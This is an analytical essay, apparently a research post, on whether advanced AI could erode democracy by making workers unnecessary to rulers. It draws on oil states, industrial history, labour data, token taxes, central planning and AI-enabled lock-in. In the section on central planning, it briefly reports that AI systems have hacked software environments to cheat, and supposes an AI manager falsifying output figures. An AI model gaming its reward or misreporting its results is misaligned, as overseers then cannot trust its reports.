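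If it matters who receives the money, the American AI industry of 2026 looks more like the oil industry before nationalisation. Its revenue goes to private companies, and the federal government still gets most of its own from personal income and payroll taxes. The United States would more closely resemble a rentier state if the government took over the leading AI companies or came to depend on taxing them. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching for this. Corporate taxes made up about 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil provides about three-quarters of Saudi Arabia's.

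Norway is the standard example of a country that found oil and stayed democratic. When it began producing oil in 1971, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials and a critical press. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 for every inhabitant. *The Intelligence Curse* also cites research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is good news for the rich democracies that are developing AI. But oil provides only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian government's revenue, and most of the rest still depends on people having jobs. Norway's democracy has therefore survived a large windfall while the state still needed workers, and nobody has tested whether a democracy can survive when it doesn't.

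Dictators with similar amounts of oil have also treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to how much each ruler feared a revolt. Oman's sultan fought a serious rebellion until 1975 and built clinics and schools partly to prevent another.

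Drago and Laine doubt that a ruler with advanced AI would need to be so generous, because he could detect rebels early and use drones against them. Von Knebel is less pessimistic and thinks elites might still provide basic services, as the Gulf monarchies do. He thinks such popular autocracies, where people would be comfortable but unable to remove the government, could be the most stable of all.

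Oil states still need some workers. In the autumn of 1978, a strike by Iranian oil workers cut production from almost 6 million barrels a day to well under 2 million, which helped bring down the Shah. The United Arab Emirates depends on labour too, but about nine in ten of its residents are foreigners, whom the government can deport. Advanced AI would reduce rulers' dependence on people more than oil or migrant labour does, because it could replace the oil workers, the builders and the police.

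In other ways AI may be less of a curse than oil. An oilfield keeps its value for decades, but an AI model loses much of its value as soon as a rival releases a better or cheaper one. Competition could force AI companies to keep spending and cut their prices, so that much of the benefit would go to their customers. A government may also find it harder to rely on AI for revenue, because an AI company can move its profits abroad, while oil stays where it is.

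### Votes, property and work that people might keep

Boix, in *Democratic capitalism at the crossroads*, a 2022 summary of his book of the same name, finds little support for the idea that automation will necessarily endanger democracy. Incomes in rich countries are ten to fifteen times higher than at the start of industrialisation, so some losses for workers from automation should cause less conflict than they did in 1830. He also doubts that robots must leave a few people owning nearly everything. He is more worried that politicians will become less accountable to voters, and that full automation could halt or reverse growth in developing countries.

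In his 2019 book, Boix had in mind automation that displaced some workers, not AI that could replace nearly all of them. Oil-rich dictatorships also suggest that high income protects democracy less well when it does not come from people's work.

Existing democracies may still be hard to destroy. *Why Democracies Survive* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2022) finds that episodes of democratic backsliding have led to survival more often than to breakdown, and attributes this to economic conditions and institutions. But Von Knebel cites a study in which only a fifth of democracies avoided breakdown once a slide towards autocracy had begun. The two probably differ over what counts as the start of a slide, since most democracies recover if every worrying episode is counted, but not if only substantial declines are. Neither result comes from a country where most people had become economically unnecessary.

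Votes could remain binding for a long time simply because officials, judges and soldiers are used to obeying whoever wins. Britain's monarchs lost nearly all their real power long ago, yet people still follow the rules that keep a king on the throne. Democracy might also last out of habit, but the comparison is not very reassuring, because the monarchy kept its ceremonies and lost its influence over policy.

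Property could replace wages as a source of income. About 58 per cent of American families owned shares in 2022, often through a pension plan, so many people would gain if AI made companies more profitable. But the richest tenth of families own roughly nine-tenths of the shares by value. Owning assets at the start of a technological revolution also doesn't guarantee lasting influence. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of English landowners, who held most of the country's wealth at the start of the industrial age but lost power to manufacturers.

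People may also continue to prefer human nurses, priests, musicians or footballers. These jobs would provide income and a sense of purpose, but little leverage over a ruler. The miners of 1912 had leverage because factories stopped without coal, and cancelling football matches would not cause comparable disruption. Carvalho adds that people who expect machines to outperform them may stop learning difficult skills, so human work could lose its value faster than progress in AI alone would suggest.

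### How much work AI had replaced by late 2026

By late 2026 AI had replaced only a small part of human work, and its clearest effect on jobs was among young people. In August 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported no widespread displacement of American workers. But they found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They had put the gap at 16 per cent in 2025. Part of the gap may be due to technology companies cutting recruitment after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

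The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). Large companies were further ahead. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But fewer than four in ten firms reported any effect on profits, about the same as a year earlier. These figures don't measure how much of a firm's work uses AI, so a company counts as a user even if only one employee drafts letters with a chatbot.

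Even in software, where AI had advanced furthest, the pace of work still depended on people. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI had increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent. A programmer who writes code faster still has to decide what to build, test it and get colleagues to agree to it.

The labour share is the most direct measure of how much an economy pays for human work. In US private business outside farming, it fell to 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. The 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues cite is for the whole economy. Most of the decline since 2000 came before 2015, when today's AI did not exist, so economists have to explain it by globalisation, the growing power of large firms and older forms of automation. A fall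 caused by AI would be hard to distinguish from this longer trend until the decline became much faster.

Workers as a whole had therefore lost little leverage by late 2026. This could change quickly or slowly. Hadshar cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would be able to do all human tasks by 2047, while several heads of AI companies expected human-level AI within a few years.

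### Replacing wages without losing leverage

Governments will need new sources of income if wages shrink. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of GDP:

*(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))*

Here *α* is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and *ε* measures how much taxed work disappears when taxes rise. If *ε* is 0.5 and workers receive 60 per cent of national income, the limit is 46 per cent of GDP. If workers receive 10 per cent, the limit is less than 10 per cent of GDP, which would not pay for a modern welfare state.

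Irwin and colleagues propose taxing the use of AI instead. AI companies already bill customers by the token, so the government could add, say, 10 cents to every dollar. Only final consumers would pay, not businesses that use AI to make something else. The money would go to the country where people used the AI, so countries without AI companies would get a share. The data centres that run the models could check how much customers had used. This would not work for people who run a model on their own computers, and the United States or China could refuse to cooperate.

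The three authors want governments to pass such taxes soon, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. That is sensible, but a government that no longer fears anyone can later repeal them. The elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's model struggles to make its promises believable for the same reason.

This can happen even in a democracy. Since 1982 Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, when oil prices were low, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. The cut made Walker unpopular, and he gave up his campaign for re-election in 2018. Alaskans then elected a governor who had promised to restore the full dividend, but he could not get the legislature to pay for it.

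Wide ownership of AI companies would be harder to undo than a yearly payment, because a government would have to confiscate people's shares instead of paying them less. Ownership would give people influence only if their shares came with votes and they coordinated those votes. Most small investors hold shares through funds, which vote on their behalf.

Carvalho puts more emphasis on competition policy. If no company or small group controlled most of the AI that an economy depended on, none could easily dictate terms to a government or to its customers. But this would not give workers back their leverage, because competing firms could still replace them with AI.

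Another approach is to keep people in positions where they can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions and limit what AI systems may own. For example, the law might require a human judge to approve every arrest and a human officer to consent before police use force. Kulveit and colleagues regard such rules mainly as stopgaps. The more time and money a rule takes, the more reason companies and ministries have to get around it. A judge who has to approve a thousand AI-written warrants a day will also soon start approving them without reading them.

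## How far the industrial precedent applies to AI

Forecasts that AI will take away people's leverage draw much of their theory and most of their evidence from industrial history. But industrialisation happened only once. It began in Britain, and the countries that followed copied, traded with and fought one another, so Germany, Japan and the United States are not independent cases. They also ended up with very different governments.

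The apparent lesson has changed over time. By the political scientist Samuel Huntington's count, only a dozen democracies were left in 1942, and an observer then could reasonably have concluded that industry favoured dictators. By 1992 the opposite conclusion seemed just as reasonable. Daniel Deudney argued in *Bounding Power* (2007) that democracies survived the twentieth century's wars largely because one of them, the United States, was as big as an empire and could rescue the others. If he is right, the outcome depended a great deal on geography.

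The average political outcome in industrial countries is therefore an unsafe guide to the political effects of AI. It is safer to ask why industry had a particular effect and whether the same cause will still operate. For example, railway strikes frightened governments because trains needed crews, so governments should fear them less if trains are driverless. *Hooray! Post-Fordism Is Finally Here!*, a post by an economic historian, identifies two questions history can help answer: whether AI will complement workers or replace them, and whether a few people or many will control it. The speed of change also matters, because people and laws can adapt to a change spread over fifty years that would overwhelm them if it happened in five.

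### Will AI spread slowly?

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that Britain's economic gains from steam power came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine (cited in IMF, 2025). The industries that used steam were at first too small to have much effect on the economy, and using it well required moving people into factories.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to follow a similar course over several decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they separate four stages: developers improve a model, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change. A better model directly speeds up only the first. They also object to counting everyone with access to a product as a user. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering "thinking"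 models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose one on any given day.

People disagree about how fast AI is spreading partly because they measure different things. Anthropic (2025), which sells AI, reported that 40 per cent of American employees used it at work, up from 20 per cent in 2023. It also reported that the internet took about five years to reach a level of use that AI reached in two. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* give the same 40 per cent for American adults, but put their use at only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The share of working hours is a better guide to whether employers still need people, though both figures are now old.

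*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares AI with earlier technologies and finds that its spread at work has been fast but not unprecedented. The paper puts the time from breakthrough to first usable product at 14 years for electricity and about six years each for computing and AI. The figure for AI depends on treating GPT-2, a 2019 language model that few people outside research ever used, as the first usable product. If ChatGPT were used instead, the gap would be ten years.

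People who expect faster change accept much of this history but doubt that it will apply to more capable systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that they think such systems could learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve their own deployment problems. A steam engine could not redesign the factory around it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many obstacles, such as regulation, lie outside the technology, but they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. This is some evidence against the view that change will be slow, but it does not refute that view, because people still supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings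 behind these figures.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not clearly beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has since beaten professional canvassers in Hackenburg and colleagues' charity experiment. The sums were tiny, but the result counts against the prediction.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that even if the effects of AI arrive gradually, it does not follow that AI is like earlier technologies, since slow change can still lead to a new kind of outcome.

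Even if AI spreads slowly through the economy, the police could adopt it quickly. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adapt. A dictator's police force is an organisation and would have to adapt, but it has a large budget, a strong motive and few legal obstacles. Chinese police were buying facial recognition before AI had changed most workplaces. Rulers might therefore have powerful AI surveillance for decades while they still needed people to work. The twentieth century would be a fairly good guide to that period, because its dictators also policed people whose labour they needed.

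### Who owns the machines, and who can copy them

Early industry had many owners. A prosperous merchant could afford a small cotton mill, and Lancashire had roughly a thousand cotton firms in 1841. No single mill owner could have shut down the industry or coerced the government. Steel and electricity later led to much larger companies.

The most advanced AI resembles the later phase, or goes beyond it. Private investment in American AI rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025, according to *AI and the Two Margins of Work*. *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025) puts Nvidia's share of the specialised chips used to train language models at about 92 per cent, and Microsoft and OpenAI's combined share of the commercial market for those models at about 70 per cent. The market for models has since become less concentrated. Reuters reported in August 2026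 that sales at Anthropic, a rival, were running at more than $65 billion a year.

Concentration matters less if others can copy the technology. Britain tried to keep its lead by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate until 1824 and banning the export of most textile machinery until 1843. Neither law worked well. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill, memorized the designs and sailed to America in 1789. He had machines spinning cotton in Rhode Island by the end of 1790.

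Kapoor and Narayanan think AI is at least as hard to contain as industrial technology was. They argue that the main techniques are well known, that rival states can match the best models within months, and that there is no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Amodei thinks chips are such a bottleneck, and that China is several years behind the United States in making advanced ones in quantity.

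One side may be right about AI models and the other about the chips that run them. A trained model is a file that someone can copy in minutes. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) contrasts the decades that steam took to spread with AI's almost instant distribution over digital networks. But watching a whole population or running a large force of drones would take huge numbers of chips, and a dissident with the same model and one computer could not match that. Easy copying may therefore stop one government from monopolising AI without doing much to protect citizens from their own government.

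### Machines that replace thinking

Industrial machines mostly replaced muscle, and people could still move to work that needed judgement or speech. *Closer to Language than Steam* calls AI a different kind of revolution because it automates thinking. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* raises the possibility that people would have no third kind of work to move to if AI replaced brain work too.

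Amodei makes a similar point about American farming. About 90 per cent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and people found other jobs as machines took over farm work. He worries that they could do so because each machine did only a small part of what humans can do.

The contrast is slightly overstated, because industrial technology also replaced some mental work. Punched-card machines, for example, took over counting and sorting from clerks. But the historical evidence covers only partial replacement of human labour. Farm workers could become machinists because factories needed machinists. We can't infer from this what would happen in an economy where machines could do the new jobs too.

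### Harm to the people who lived through it

*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is less comforting than many readers think. It argues that farming worsened health for about ten thousand years and that industry harmed most of the people it immediately affected for about a century, although later generations gained a great deal. Vaccines and sanitation helped people from the start, but the post suggests that technologies which change production and coordination first benefit people who already have power.

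Some of the post's evidence is poor. It claims that more than a third of the British population worked in a factory in 1840, but official returns for 1839 counted only about 420,000 textile factory workers in a population of more than 18 million. It also took a list of transformative technologies from ChatGPT and then asked a question that it admits was leading. But it is open about its tiny sample, and its main point does not depend on these errors. Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that a "normal" technology must be harmless, and they want governments to prepare for the damage.

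The handloom weavers are the best-known example of such harm. Acemoglu and Johnson studied them in a 2024 paper, which MIT's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* summarises. Spinning machines at first made the weavers better off, because cheap yarn increased demand for weavers. Cotton grew from about 1 per cent of Britain's economy in the early 1780s to at least 7 per cent by 1813. In 1806 a handloom weaver earned about twice as much as a cotton factory worker. By 1820 he earned 25 per cent less, and real wages in the trade fell to about a quarter of their peak and kept falling.

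Hundreds of thousands of weavers stayed in the trade anyway. Many disliked the discipline and danger of the factories, which in any case did not have enough jobs for them all. Handloom weavers outnumbered cotton factory workers until 1833.

Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that new technology raises wages only if it creates new tasks or increases demand in related industries, and only if workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. The weavers had very little power. Unions were illegal until 1824, few workers could vote, and in 1808 Parliament refused the weavers a minimum wage.

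The power loom probably explains less of the early fall in wages than the MIT summary suggests. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, compared with roughly 240,000 handloom weavers. Weaving plain cloth was easy to learn, so newcomers, including Irish migrants and soldiers back from the wars, also pushed pay down. Poor bargaining power is a convincing part of the explanation, but the size of its effect is unknown because no comparable group of weavers had unions and votes.

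The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours faster innovation, rejects the wider story of long wage stagnation. Its *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* cites research finding that workers made large material gains after 1820 and that labour's share of income hardly changed between 1820 and 1870. It attributes much of the earlier hardship to war debts and bad harvests. It also puts labour productivity growth at less than 0.4 per cent a year from 1770 to 1830, or at most 27 per cent over the sixty years. On these figures, productivity grew too little to create a vast new fortune that owners could have kept from their workers.

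This is a good reason to doubt that factory owners took nearly all the gains for half a century. It is a weaker reply to Acemoglu and Johnson, who say wages were flat only from the late 1700s into the 1820s. ITIF also does not discuss the weavers, and average wages can rise while one large group loses most of its income.

After the 1820s, factories needed more and more workers, who eventually won unions and the vote. This may matter more for AI than the weavers' losses. If institutions determine who gains from a technology, and people won those institutions because employers and governments needed workers, advanced AI could cause similar losses without the later recovery, because it could reduce that need.

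### Feudalism and autocracy

Amodei draws a more hopeful lesson from the Industrial Revolution, though he offers it only as a stronger version of his own view. He suggests that just as industry made feudalism unworkable, AI could lead people to conclude that democracy is the only viable form of government for a good future. He reasons that AI-enabled totalitarianism would be too terrible to accept.

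This argument shifts from what can work to what people should tolerate. Landowners did not free their serfs out of a belief that feudalism was intolerable. Russia freed its serfs in 1861, before it had much industry, partly because Britain and France had beaten it in the Crimean War. Industrial rivals had made the old system dangerous for its own rulers. AI would threaten autocrats in the same way only if democracies used it better, and Amodei fears that autocrats may use it extremely well.

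*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* explains that landed aristocrats lost power to manufacturers because the most valuable kind of property changed. Factories could earn more than farmland and grow much faster, so industrialists who started with less wealth overtook the landowners. If AI likewise earns more and grows faster than today's assets, power would pass to its owners.

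The end of feudalism also did not bring democracy everywhere. Japan abolished its feudal domains in 1871 but had a military-dominated government in the 1930s. The Soviet Union was industrial and not feudal, but it was a dictatorship. Industry made feudalism unworkable and left room for several other forms of rule, including new kinds of dictatorship. AI might do the same, and the form of rule it makes unworkable could be democracy.

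### Could AI make central planning work?

In a 2018 essay, Harari argues that twentieth-century technology favoured dispersed decision-making because nobody could process all of a country's information in one place, which helped the United States outperform the Soviet Union. AI can analyse enormous amounts of data centrally and often improves with more of it, so centralised control, once a handicap for dictatorships, could become an advantage. For example, a government that collected every citizen's DNA and medical records might develop better medicine than countries that protected privacy.

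In 1920, Ludwig von Mises claimed that socialist planners could not calculate rationally, because without markets for machines and raw materials they would have no prices to show whether a tonne of steel was worth more in a bridge or a tractor. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could set prices by trial and error, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when goods piled up. In an essay published in 1967, he added that a computer could solve the equations for these prices directly.

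The equations are harder to solve than Lange thought. The Soviet economy had about 12 million products, and with a standard method the computing time grows roughly as the number of products to the power of 3.5. In 2012 the statistician Cosma Shalizi supposed that a computer could plan for 12,000 products in one second. Planning for 12 million, a thousand times as many, would then take 1,000^3.5 seconds, or about a thousand years. Faster chips and approximate answers would greatly reduce this time, especially since most products need only a few inputs. A lack of computing power alone is therefore unlikely to rule out planning forever.

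Friedrich Hayek's objection, from 1945, is harder to answer. Much useful knowledge is local and temporary, such as a foreman's sense that one machine jams in damp weather, and nobody reports it to central planners. AI with cameras and sensors could capture some of this knowledge. It might also replace managers who lie about output to protect their careers. But Amodei says AI systems have already cheated by hacking software environments. An AI manager trained to meet a quota might learn to falsify its output figures, as bosses in the Gulag did. Independent firms would also have AI, and their new products and faster decisions would make the economy more complicated to plan.

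Frey applies Hayek's point to invention. He argues that planners can manage standardised production but do badly when nobody knows which idea will work. The Soviet Union ran its microelectronics from a planned city, Zelenograd, while engineers in Silicon Valley could leave one firm and start another. Japan had a different version of the problem. Its car workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones by 1980, but about two-thirds of its research went into improving processes, and its companies struggled when the most important innovations moved to software. Frey adds that a language model trained in 1633 would have produced arguments that the sun goes round the Earth.

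Frey's cases do not isolate the effect of dictatorship. Japan was a democracy with private companies, and Silicon Valley relied heavily on orders from the American military in its early years. Frey also pointed to language models' score of about 5 per cent on the ARC reasoning test as a sign that making them bigger was not enough. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on the test's first version. New training methods produced much of that progress, which fits Frey's belief in experiment, but the progress weakens his suggestion that language models were close to their limits.

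Harari is more likely to be right about administration than about invention. AI could help a dictator allocate electricity or hospital beds, and better administration might be enough to keep him in power. He could also copy what freer countries invent, as the Soviet Union did in the late 1960s, when it based its computers on IBM's System/360. Copying would leave him somewhat behind, and it would work only while freer countries exist.

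### Would an AI-based dictatorship last longer?

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that totalitarian regimes rarely fall to revolts from below. More often, their own leaders relax them, because the founder dies or his successors stop believing in the ideology. Khrushchev ended mass terror after Stalin, and Deng Xiaoping dismantled much of Mao's system. The existence of richer and freer countries speeds up the loss of belief, since even loyal officials can see that their own country is falling behind. Caplan feared that longer lives for rulers, better screening of successors and above all a world government could remove these weaknesses. He guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a worldwide totalitarian government arising within a thousand years and lasting for another thousand.

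His argument concerns how totalitarian a regime remains, not whether it survives. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime outlived the leader in 92 per cent of cases. China's Communist Party is still in power half a century after Mao's death. North Korea has gone through two successions and softened very little. An AI that screened officials for loyalty and kept to the founder's doctrine would therefore do more to keep a dictatorship harsh than to keep it in power.

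Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman go much further in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). They argue that advanced AI could let an institution pursue fixed goals for millions of years or longer. It would work roughly like this:

1. The founders store their goals digitally, in many distant places. If one copy becomes damaged, the others can correct it.
2. AI systems that share these goals apply them to new situations. Consulting or restoring an unchanged original prevents the goals from drifting.
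3. The same systems run the police, the army and the economy, so no human successor has to believe in anything.
4. The institution becomes strong enough to defeat rebels and foreign rivals and to survive natural disasters.

They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and they assume that people can build AI that reliably has the intended goals. Any error in the first version would persist. The founders would also have to agree on what to preserve, and a dictator who wants to be able to change his policies may not want machines that hold him to earlier ones. A system flexible enough to handle unforeseen events would have some room to reinterpret its instructions, while a rigid one might respond to those events disastrously.

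Removing one cause of collapse would also prolong a dictatorship less than it might seem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dictatorship has a 2 per cent chance of falling each year, and that half of that risk comes from succession. Its chance of lasting a century is about 13 per cent. If AI removed the succession risk, that chance would rise to 37 per cent, but the chance of lasting a thousand years would still be only about one in 23,000. The regime would need to keep its yearly risk from all causes below 0.07 per cent to have an even chance of lasting that long.

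Foreign rivals are the hardest of these risks to remove. The Khmer Rouge and the Nazis both lost power to foreign armies, and a state with AI police could still lose a war to a state with better AI. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore consider a case in which most of the world's economic and military powers back the institution from the start. A dictator who ruled only one country would be much less secure and would also have to worry that a foreign power had tampered with the machines guarding him.
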